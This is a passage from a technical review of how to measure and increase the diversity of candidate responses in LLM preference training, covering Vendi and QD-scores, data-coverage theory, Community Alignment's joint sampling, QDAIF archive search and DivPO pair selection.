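If a designer has already defined an archive, its cells provide simpler measures. Cell coverage ignores balance, so a cell with one response counts as much as a cell with fifteen. Entropy over cells corrects this. If $p_c$ is the share of responses in cell $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

and $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of occupied cells. Neither measure takes account of how different the cells are.

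Both also depend on how the grid is set up. Friedman and Dieng object that someone has to choose the bin size. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) adds that a grid with badly chosen outer limits can fail to capture the actual variety. If an axis for length runs to 5,000 words and every reply has fewer than 300, most cells will stay empty however much the replies differ in other ways.

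Some papers avoid a fixed grid. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to group equivalent responses and divides the number of groups by the number of responses. That ratio falls as the sample grows, because new responses increasingly belong to existing groups. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes "diversity coverage", which measures how much of the space of valid answers a set covers. A paper that reports coverage should therefore state the denominator.

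The QD-score includes quality by adding up the elites' scores, $f$:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c\ \text{occupied}} f(\text{elite}_c)$$

Because the QD-score sums the elites' scores, it can be misleading when those scores come from a reward model. An archive with two elites scoring 7 and 6 has a QD-score of 13, while one with seven elites scoring 2 each has a QD-score of 14. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the totals to 9 and 0, which reverses the ranking of the two archives even though no predicted preference changes under the Bradley-Terry model. A QD-score therefore needs a scale on which zero means worthless, and readers need to see the coverage and the elites' average quality as well.

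*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) instead multiplies the Vendi score by the average quality of the responses. Unlike the QD-score, the resulting score counts every response, including the poor ones that an archive would discard.

### A worked example

For example, a set might contain four replies to the grieving user, some secular and some spiritual. Their embeddings are identical within each kind and orthogonal between kinds. The secular replies each score 7 for quality, and the spiritual ones each score 6.

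With two secular replies and two spiritual ones, four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. The eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2, which gives a Vendi score of 2.00. With three secular replies and one spiritual, only three pairs are mixed, and the mean distance falls to 0.50. The eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and the Vendi score is 1.75.

The last two columns of the table use the even split again. In one, the two kinds have a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0, which is more realistic for replies to the same prompt. In the other, the spiritual replies are poor and score 2.

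| Measure | Split 2–2 | Split 3–1 | 2–2, kinds 0.8 similar | 2–2, spiritual replies poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Occupied cells | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of cells | 2.00 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| QD-score | 13 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Quality-weighted Vendi score | 13.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Coverage is the same in all four columns. The QD-score changes with quality but not with imbalance, because it uses only the best reply in each cell. The quality-weighted Vendi score changes with both, but it is 9.0 in two columns for different reasons, and a reader cannot tell which reason applies from the score alone.

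In the third column, two distinct and equally common kinds of reply give a Vendi score of only 1.38, although Karouzos and colleagues describe Vendi scores as numbers of "effective modes". With ordinary text embeddings, the score is better for comparing sets than for counting modes.

### Telling lost errors from lost variety

A model that makes many different mistakes looks diverse. If training removes the mistakes, every measure of diversity may fall even though users have lost nothing they wanted. Quality-filtered diversity separates this effect from a loss of useful variety by measuring the diversity of all the responses and then of only the correct or acceptable ones.

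Karouzos and colleagues applied this method to tasks with checkable answers. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and computed the mean embedding distance for all 16 and for the correct ones alone. The table compares the base model of Olmo 3 with its final Instruct version on coding problems (HumanEval), school maths (GSM8K) and instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval).

| Task | All responses: base → Instruct | Correct responses: base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
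|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

On the coding problems, excluding incorrect programs removes about nine tenths of the apparent loss of diversity. On IFEval, nearly all of the loss remains when incorrect responses are excluded, so the correct responses had become more alike.

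The average distances of 0.123 for the base model and 0.091 for the Instruct model cover different sets of prompts. Measuring a distance requires at least two correct responses, so prompts that a model almost never solves drop out of its average, and the base model solved few of the coding problems. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts on which both models have enough correct responses. For the Vendi score, it would also use the same number of correct responses from each model, because the score can't exceed the number of responses.

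Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the filter has to be a minimum score from a judge or a reward model. If the reward model underrates an unusual kind of reply, the filter will discard good replies of that kind and the diversity measurement will miss them, so someone should read a sample of what the filter removes.

In preference data, the diversity of rejected responses also matters and should be reported separately. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) reports diversity separately for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. In one of its baseline runs on GSM8K, the mean distance was 0.111 among correct solutions and 0.168 among incorrect ones. A single figure for both would have depended partly on how often the model was wrong.

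### What else changes the numbers

Sample size affects most of these measures. With more responses, coverage and the Vendi score tend to rise and distinct-n tends to fall, but the expected mean pairwise distance stays the same. Small samples also often miss rare kinds of response. If a model gives a spiritual reply one time in five, a sample of four contains none 41% of the time, compared with 3% for a sample of sixteen. Even sixteen samples miss a kind that appears one time in a hundred 85% of the time, so the absence of a kind from a sample is weak evidence that the model no longer produces it.

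Sampling settings also affect measured diversity. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model at a temperature of 1.0 and at 0.6, the value they used throughout their study. At 0.6, EAD was 18% lower, mean embedding distance 11% lower and the contradiction score 3% lower. But they also used a higher top-p at 0.6 (0.95 instead of 0.7), which excludes fewer of the least likely tokens. That would normally add variety, so the effect of temperature alone is probably larger.

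Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain which tasks had varied responses. Answers to GSM8K and to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, averaged about 140 words each, but their mean distances were 0.128 and 0.262. This comparison between tasks doesn't rule out that one model looks more or less varied than another on the same prompt because it writes more. Software may also cut off text beyond an embedding model's maximum input length, in which case two long stories that differ only in their endings will look identical.

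The choice of embedding model can change the result too. Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known variety, balance and disparity, then checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one embedding model, strong on balance but weak on variety with another, and reasonable on both with a third. An embedding that captures style could not detect differences in meaning. They advise against mean pairwise distance. Their first choice is Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, and their second is the Vendi score.

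That advice may not hold for candidate sets, which are far smaller. For example, they recommend measuring variety by Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the worked example, this is 0 for the even split, because every reply has an exact duplicate, and 0.25 for the 3–1 split, so the less balanced set scores as more diverse.

### How well the measures match human judgement

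Embedding distance does well when the differences between responses are large. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a benchmark of five-response sets by crowd workers, each labelled as having high or low diversity. On one part of the benchmark, the best single cut-off on an embedding measure classified 89.7% of sets correctly, compared with 84.6% for their own measure. Their measure multiplies how unpredictable a response is to a language model, given the other responses, by how plausible the responses are individually.

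In parts of the benchmark, a worker wrote five different continuations of a text for the high-diversity set, then paraphrased one of them five times for the low-diversity set. Real candidate sets rarely differ so clearly. Khoriaty and colleagues also found that some of the paraphrased endings were unusually dramatic, which distorts any measure that relies on surprise. They reject the common practice of using sampling temperature in place of human labels, because a higher temperature does not necessarily produce more meaningful variety.

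Jain and colleagues showed annotators pairs of GPT-4o responses, which are closer to real use. Embedding distance matched the annotators' verdicts better than vocabulary did. The classifier behind the grouping measure in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* did slightly worse than either, with a correlation of 0.60. For questions with several right answers, its correlation was only 0.13, though that figure comes from 15 pairs.

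Language-model judges can correctly rank two models by the diversity of their responses. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) asked people and a judge which of two models gave the more varied set of four responses, and the judge agreed with the people on most prompts. The comparison was fairly easy because one of the models had been trained to give more diverse responses.

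Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. They gave one training method a lower relative diversity score than the automatic measure did. The paper suggests that people hesitate to call a set of poor stories diverse. If so, automatic measures should agree better with people once low-quality stories are filtered out.

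### A measurement protocol

No standard protocol exists, but the following steps avoid most of the problems above.

1. Sample 16 responses per prompt, with the same temperature, top-p and length limit for every model. If a candidate set has only four responses, compare it with random groups of four from the sixteen.

2. Report at least one measure of wording and one of meaning, such as EAD and mean embedding distance. A Vendi score computed from the same embeddings is easier to interpret but, as Karouzos and colleagues note, does not provide independent confirmation. Add coverage and entropy over cells if an archive exists, and a contradiction score or labels for viewpoint if the prompts concern opinions.

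3. Choose the quality filter before looking at the results. Report each measure for all responses and for the acceptable ones, along with how many passed.

4. Compute each measure for every prompt separately, then average. An average of 0.3 may hide the fact that half the prompts score 0.6 and the other half 0, so report the spread as well. Then pool the responses to all prompts and measure them together. The pooled figure depends heavily on how varied the prompts are and cannot replace the first one, but it can reveal that a model uses the same tone for everything or never fills a certain cell.

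5. Give confidence intervals, and calculate them by resampling prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about the model. If the mean distance varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval is about ±0.03 with 50 prompts and ±0.01 with 500. When two models answer the same prompts, resample the differences between them, which usually gives a narrower interval.

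6. Apply the same steps to the candidates, to the chosen and rejected responses, and to the trained model. In preliminary experiments, Qin and colleagues found that the diversity of the responses selected for training affected the model's later diversity more than the diversity of the whole pool did. If the candidates are varied but the chosen responses are not, the variety disappeared when the team selected pairs. If the chosen responses are varied but the trained model's are not, it disappeared in training.

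## Generating candidate responses that differ

If every candidate reply to the grieving user is secular, the judges' choices can't show whether they would have preferred a religious one.

### What a shared feature hides

Suppose that the reward is linear. Each response has a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$. The reward model's loss on one pair is then

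$$-\log \sigma\big(\theta \cdot [\,\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, so a feature with the same value in both has no effect on the loss, whatever its weight.

Suppose three secular replies are scored from 0 to 2 on tenderness and on religious content. They score 2, 1 and 0 on tenderness, and all score 0 on religious content. A judge compares each pair and always prefers the more tender reply. If the model's weight on tenderness is 1, the losses for the three pairs are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, whether its weight on religious content is 3, 0 or −3. These comparisons therefore can't determine the weight on religious content, but that weight strongly affects predictions for replies outside the data. If one point of religious content is added to a reply, the predicted probability that people will prefer the new version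 is 95%, 50% or 5%, respectively. The weight would also be undetermined if all three replies were deeply religious.

A set can also vary in both features and still be inadequate, as the table shows.

| Candidates (tenderness, religious content) | Differences in the three pairs | What training can learn |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0) | The weight on tenderness |
| (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) | The sum of the two weights |
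| (2, 0), (1, 2), (0, 0) | (1, −2), (2, 0), (1, 2) | Both weights |

In the middle row, tenderness and religious content increase together, so a preference for the first reply could be due to either. A set of two tender religious replies and two brisk secular ones has the same problem. Including one reply for each combination of tone and content avoids this problem.

No candidate in the bottom row is both very tender and very religious, but the two weights are enough to predict the reward for such a reply. So if the features' effects on reward add up, candidates need to vary along each feature separately, but they don't have to fill every cell of an archive. If people like religious replies only when they are tender, the effects don't add up, and the judge has to see more of the combinations.

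### Theory of data coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this argument into a bound on the error. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference in features within pair $i$, $n$ for the number of pairs and $d$ for the number of features. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy

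$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

where $C$ is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks as the pairs accumulate, but the matrix $\Sigma$ determines which errors it limits. Let $e_1$ be the error in the weight on tenderness and $e_2$ the error in the weight on religious content. For the three rows of the table, the expression under the left-hand root is $2e_1^2$, then $2(e_1+e_2)^2$, then $2e_1^2 + 2.67e_2^2$. With the all-secular candidates, $e_2$ can be as large as it likes even after a million comparisons.

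A shared feature does no harm as long as the policy keeps producing responses that share it. Zhu and colleagues give an example of two responses that have the same first feature and differ in the second, so choosing between them requires only the second feature's weight. But once the policy can write a response without the shared feature, the reward model has to use a weight it never learned.

Choosing responses by their estimated reward alone can then give poor results. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that does this falls short of the best policy's reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the estimate is based on. A pessimistic method, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly, approaches the best policy as the data grow. This protects against falsely high scores, and the drift penalty in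 RLHF has a similar effect. But a pessimistic policy would also avoid religious replies that people might have preferred.

The theory suggests finding out by comparing the two responses whose difference the existing data cover least. After the all-secular comparisons, a one-point difference in religious content would score 3.16 on their measure and a one-point difference in tenderness 0.69 (with 0.1 added to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ so that the calculation works). The rule would therefore pick a religious reply and a secular one, but only if someone had generated a religious reply.

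Real reward models aren't linear, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed. A neural network will give religious content some weight anyway, based on its pretraining and on similar responses it was trained on. That weight may be about right, but if it's wrong, the preference data can't correct it.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study what poor coverage does to the policy. They assume that the candidates come from the reference model and measure coverage by the smallest constant $C$ for which

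$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

holds for all prompts and responses. Global coverage requires one such constant for every possible policy $\pi$. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If the reference model writes a particular religious reply once in 10,000 samples, $C$ has to be at least 10,000 to include a policy that always writes it. If the reference model never writes it, no constant is large enough.

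Song and colleagues prove that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, whereas RLHF needs only local coverage. DPO applies its drift penalty only to responses in the dataset, so the policy can move probability to absent responses without increasing the loss. RLHF samples from the policy during training and penalises that drift directly. Song and colleagues also added to DPO a penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples, and this combined method beat plain DPO on summarisation and a general chat benchmark.

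Narrow candidate sets are riskier with DPO than with RLHF, which samples fresh responses during training. But those samples don't show whether people want religious replies either, because RLHF keeps the policy close to a reference model that rarely writes them.

### How narrow ordinary samples are

The obvious way to get several candidates is to sample the same model repeatedly at a fairly high temperature. In their Community Alignment study, Zhang and colleagues compared responses sampled this way with what people want.

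They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, participation in decisions).

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and each person saw 20 of them. People chose among four responses to each prompt: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts. A person's position on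 a dimension was the average of their choices, with 1 for secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 for balanced, and 0 for traditional or survival.

Then 21 models each answered the same prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. The judge was right on 80–91% of the hand-labelled responses from the survey, depending on the language and dimension.

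In English, almost every model's average fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Forty-one percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. People's scores were spread in much the same way in all five countries.

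The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch because it excludes every case in which a person chose the default Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues reasonably left these choices out because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. But people's scores moved towards self-expression when the team put the choices back.

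The human scores are also noisy. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and after the exclusions the average American had only five or six choices left across both. Averages of so few choices vary widely even among people with identical values. The models' averages vary less because they cover all the relevant prompts.

A separate count avoids both problems. In sets of four samples from one model, at least one response expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets and survival values in 30%, averaged across the models. Changing the temperature did not consistently help. A higher temperature varies the wording, but a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

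### Asking for several different responses at once

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a model writes a religious reply a quarter of the time. If it samples independently, 68% of sets of four will include at least one religious reply. If it instead writes exactly one religious reply in every set of four, the overall share is still a quarter.

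In one study, a single model produced differing candidate responses when given the instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model wrote all four in one go, so it could take the earlier ones into account when writing the later ones. The instruction didn't name any of the four values in the study.

A model can produce more varied responses when it writes several together than when each is sampled independently. For example, when a user was procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for five minutes first, and the fourth defended slowing down as valuable in itself.

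Across the models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. If all prompts had the same chance of producing such responses, independent sampling would need about 23 samples to reach 60% for traditional responses and nine to reach 53% for survival responses. In practice it would need more, because some prompts rarely produce them. The instruction probably both makes the rare values more common overall and spreads them across sets, but the study does not separate the two effects.

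### What models learned from each kind of set

To test whether more varied sets of responses improve training, Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 prompts from PRISM and built three datasets. The first contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The second kept PRISM's original responses, which 21 models had written independently. For the third, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses together under the new instruction. A GPT-4o judge then chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value.

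The team trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these choices and tested them on 608 other prompts. The table shows how often the judge rated a DPO-trained model as expressing the target value better than the original model did. A result of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Model | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, written together |
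|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 8B | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| | 70B | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 8B | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| | 70B | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| | 70B | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 8B | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| | 70B | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Drawing responses from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values and hardly at all with secular-rational and self-expression values. Having one model write the responses together helped much more, even with the latter two, which were already common in the independent samples. This fits the linear example, because learning a preference for secular replies also requires religious ones to compare them with.

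The team also tried GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Responses written together gave the best result in all 24 combinations of fine-tuning method, value and model size. Of the 24 results, 16 fell within the summary range of about 70–90%, one was higher and seven were lower. Five of those seven were for secular-rational values, where the original model was already hard to beat. Responses written together did worse than the 21-model data only once, in a test without fine-tuning where the 8B model was given ten examples of responses that favoured survival values in its prompt (43% against 49%).

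The GRPO comparisons are less evenly matched than the DPO ones. With independent samples, the models tended to collapse into refusing requests or just answering "no", so the team often raised the drift penalty, in some cases from 0.05 or 0.1 to 0.4. A stronger penalty pulls the win rate towards 50%. In the four cases where the two Llama-only datasets had the same penalty, responses written together still did better, by 6 to 32 percentage points.

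The claim that one model beats 21 also calls for caution, because the two datasets differ in more than sampling method. PRISM limited responses to 256 tokens and drew them from different models. The comparison between the two Llama datasets is better evidence for the sampling method because both use the same model.

### One judge and two chosen dimensions

One objection is that GPT-4o did both the labelling and the grading. Zhang and colleagues reply that even if GPT-4o misunderstands "traditional", a model trained on its choices should learn to satisfy its interpretation of the word, yet models trained on independent samples mostly did not.

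That reply is convincing for the failure of independent sampling but less so for the success of the alternative, because a model can raise its win rate by learning the judge's quirks. On 120 comparisons the team labelled by hand, the judge scored 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival one, with half marks for wrongly calling a tie or missing one. So some of the 96% win rate for self-expression may come from phrases that GPT-4o associates with the value. A second judge or human raters could have checked this.

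Zhang and colleagues chose the two value dimensions in advance, so the results may not apply to other differences. They based the choice partly on an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, in which participants judged responses that varied along four dimensions and wrote their own preferred answers. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences best. The team also argues that a preference dataset should at least capture differences this broad, so a failure to do so is informative even though human values have many other dimensions.

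They concede that their positive result is weaker, since ideally they would show that the method helps with many kinds of preference. They support it with sets of responses, such as those in the procrastination example, that differ in ways neither dimension captures. These sets show that the candidates vary, but not that a model trained on them learns more. The instruction also specifies diverse values, so it may do little to produce differences in clarity or accuracy.

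### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among one default answer and three responses written together. In later turns, they chose among four responses written together.

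At least ten people judged the same set of responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study where they disagreed. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The team removed more than 350 annotators who failed quality checks and released subsets totalling 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The annotators were more educated than the general population, and all of them needed some English to follow the instructions.

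Zhang and colleagues expect the most meaningful test of their sampling method to come from work that builds on the dataset. Their own training experiments used the judge's labels on PRISM prompts, not these human choices.

### Searching an archive with a language model

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), the MAP-Elites search behind the spy stories, goes further than a single instruction. It works as follows for opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive.

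1. A person writes three example opinions, one negative, one neutral and one positive, to start the archive.

2. The algorithm puts a few texts from the archive into a prompt that begins "Here is a random example of", and a language model continues with a new one. This needs no special training, because language models tend to continue a list with something similar.

3. Another language model answers yes or no to a question about whether the text is a good, realistic opinion on the topic. The probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no" becomes the quality score.

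4. The same model labels the opinion "positive" or "negative", and the probabilities of the two labels give its position on the axis.

5. The algorithm keeps or discards the new text by the usual MAP-Elites rule. The cells are narrower near the ends of the axis, because equal steps in the model's probabilities do not match equal steps in how positive a text seems to people.

The team ran the search five times for each opinion or story task and compared it with four simpler methods. QDAIF had the highest QD-score in every task, but a language model supplied those scores. When co-authors and colleagues rated sets of elites from each method without knowing which method had produced which texts, QDAIF's advantage was much smaller.

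| Method | QD-score from human ratings | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |
| Repeated sampling with the same examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Repeated sampling with the examples reordered | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 |

By this measure, QDAIF barely beat repeated sampling from a fixed prompt with three well-chosen examples, and its texts were slightly worse on average. The study was small, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

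In one test, GPT-4 wrote poems in five genres and five tones. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem. It still left some combinations of genre and tone empty, including ones for limericks. Telling GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite improved the results, but asking for a new poem in a random genre and tone did about as well. With an older version of GPT-4, the search did better than these direct requests, which suggests that its advantage shrinks as models get better at following instructions.

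Human and model ratings of quality mostly agreed, but they agreed less on the texts that the model rated highest, between 0.995 and 1. The team suspects that the search had found wording that scored well without being good. For example, an early version of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* scored reviews of the film *Die Hard* by their similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, one elite read "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

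The axes can also distort the results. When the team sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories were mostly about the hero, with little about what happened between the two characters.

The number of calls required is another obstacle. With two axes, each iteration takes one call to write a text and three to score it, so a run of 2,000 iterations needs 8,000 calls. The scoring calls are short, but building an archive for each of the 5,463 PRISM training prompts would take about 44 million calls, compared with 5,463 for negatively correlated sampling.

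### Training on what the search finds

Both versions of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggest using archives as fine-tuning data, but neither tests this. The closest experiments use tasks with checkable answers, as in Moussa and colleagues' archive of database queries.

Röpke and colleagues tested their evolving archive of maths problems by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. They score a problem by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance the model solves it. Training on problems the model had rewritten worked better than either standard reinforcement learning or selecting useful problems without rewriting them. They also describe SPARQ, another system that evolves a set of maths problems, but only once, before supervised fine-tuning. SPARQ improved results considerably on unfamiliar kinds of problem but only a little on familiar ones.

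These archives store problems, so they show that a model can benefit from training on evolved prompts. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that builds an archive of open-ended replies, takes preference pairs from it and trains a chatbot on them. Such an experiment would need to compare the archive with replies written together, which take far fewer resources to produce and already have a large effect.

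### Choosing a method

For most open-ended prompts, asking one model for several different responses at once is the best place to start. It takes little more compute than ordinary sampling and has the strongest evidence from training. It is a poor choice for questions with one right answer.

The instruction alone doesn't guarantee a useful set, because a model asked for different values may make the religious reply the warmest or longest every time, as in the middle row of the first table. If a team knows which features matter, it can request the combinations directly: tender and religious, tender and secular, brisk and religious, brisk and secular. It should then check what the model wrote. Including an ordinary sample, as Community Alignment does in the first turn, lets the judge compare unusual replies with what the model would normally say.

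Using several models is worthwhile if their responses are already available, but the PRISM results suggest that this doesn't replace explicitly asking for variety. Archive search makes most sense for a small number of important prompts where direct requests leave cells empty. A team that tries it could borrow three safeguards from Röpke and colleagues. Their system rejects rewrites that are worded too much like their parents, chooses heavily rewritten items as parents less often, and regularly replaces a few archive items with clean originals so that errors don't build up.

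## Choosing which pairs of responses to train on

Varied candidate responses affect the policy only through the preference pairs that a team draws from them. Ouyang and colleagues used every possible pair. Many teams now score the candidates with a reward model and keep one pair per prompt, the highest-scoring response and the lowest, which discards 14 responses when there are 16 candidates.

It also ignores variety. Suppose that half the replies to the grieving user are spiritual, but the reward model always scores the best spiritual reply slightly below the best secular one. Every chosen reply will then be secular. Spiritual replies can appear in the data only as rejected ones, so training may make them rarer than if nobody had sampled them.

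### Rare good responses against common bad ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, proposed a different rule, DivPO, which keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only which pairs it trains on. For each prompt, it works as follows.

1. Sample a set of responses from the model and score each one with a reward model.

2. Find the range between the lowest and highest scores, and take a fixed percentage of it, the threshold ρ. Responses within that distance of the top form the chosen pool, and those within that distance of the bottom form the rejected pool.

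3. Take the rarest response from the chosen pool and the commonest from the rejected pool, and train on that pair.

When ρ is 0%, this is the same as pairing the best response with the worst, and when it is 50%, every response falls into one of the two pools.

The table shows eight invented replies to the grieving user, with ρ at 10%. The scores run from 0.20 to 0.90, so the threshold is 10% of the 0.70 range, or 0.07. Replies scoring at least 0.83 can be chosen, and replies scoring at most 0.27 can be rejected.

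| Reply | Reward | Share of the model's replies | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender and secular | 0.90 | 40% | Chosen |
| Brisk and secular | 0.88 | 20% | Chosen |
| Tender and spiritual | 0.85 | 2% | Chosen |
| List of books on grief | 0.60 | 10% | Neither |
| Question about what happened | 0.50 | 8% | Neither |
| Helpline number and nothing else | 0.30 | 5% | Neither |
| "Time heals all wounds" | 0.25 | 14% | Rejected |
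| A joke | 0.20 | 1% | Rejected |

The usual rule would pair the tender secular reply with the joke, so training would reinforce what the model already writes most and suppress something it hardly ever writes. DivPO pairs the spiritual reply with "Time heals all wounds". The chosen reply scores 0.05 less than the secular one, but training on this pair reinforces a good kind of reply that the model rarely gives and suppresses a bad kind that it often gives.

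Because the threshold is relative, it doesn't guarantee quality. If the joke had scored −3.00, the range would have been 3.90, and the list of books would have entered the chosen pool. If all eight replies had been bad, the best of them would still have counted as good. A minimum standard would prevent both problems, but a team has to set it for each prompt, since Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. For example, the team could require a chosen response to score at least as well as a stronger model's answer.

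Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity. The first is the model's own probability for the response. The second counts how often the response's words occur in the rest of the pool. For the third, a language model picks the most and least unusual responses. Unlike the shares in the table, none of these directly measures how common a kind of reply is, so a secular reply in odd wording could be rated rarer than the spiritual one. The probability of a whole response falls with its length, so the first measure rates long replies as rarer unless the team corrects for this. A team that already has a behaviour descriptor could count replies per cell instead.

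### What DivPO gained and what it cost

The first experiment used a single prompt asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues gave every correctly formatted output the same reward, so each of DivPO's main pairs contained two such outputs, and the one with rarer details was the preferred response. The researchers also paired valid outputs with invalid ones to keep the format intact. The supervised and DPO baselines learned only to produce valid outputs.

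Each model then generated 10,000 people. Diversity is the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three details. The DivPO rows use word frequency.

| Method | Training samples | Diversity | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | Fixed | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | Fixed | 45.0% | 98.7% |
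| Supervised fine-tuning | Fresh at each step | 17.1% | 99.5% |
| DPO | Fresh at each step | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO | Fresh at each step | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6% increase in diversity reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. DivPO produced more than six times as many different values as DPO. The comparison with the original model probably understates DivPO's gain, because fewer than half of that model's outputs were valid and the share of different values tends to be higher in a smaller sample.

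This is strong evidence that pair selection can make a model's answers to one prompt more varied. It does not show how well the effect carries over to other prompts. Neither the format check nor the general reward model used to grade quality specifically tests whether a rare city exists.

Each prompt in the second experiment asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The team sampled 100 responses for each of 5,000 titles, trained on the selected pairs, and tested on 1,000 new titles with 16 responses each. They used the reward model ArmoRM both to select the pairs and to grade the results. The win rate below is against the original model, and the DivPO rows use the probability the model assigns to a response as the measure of rarity.

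| Method | Different words in 16 responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.8 | 83% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 88% |
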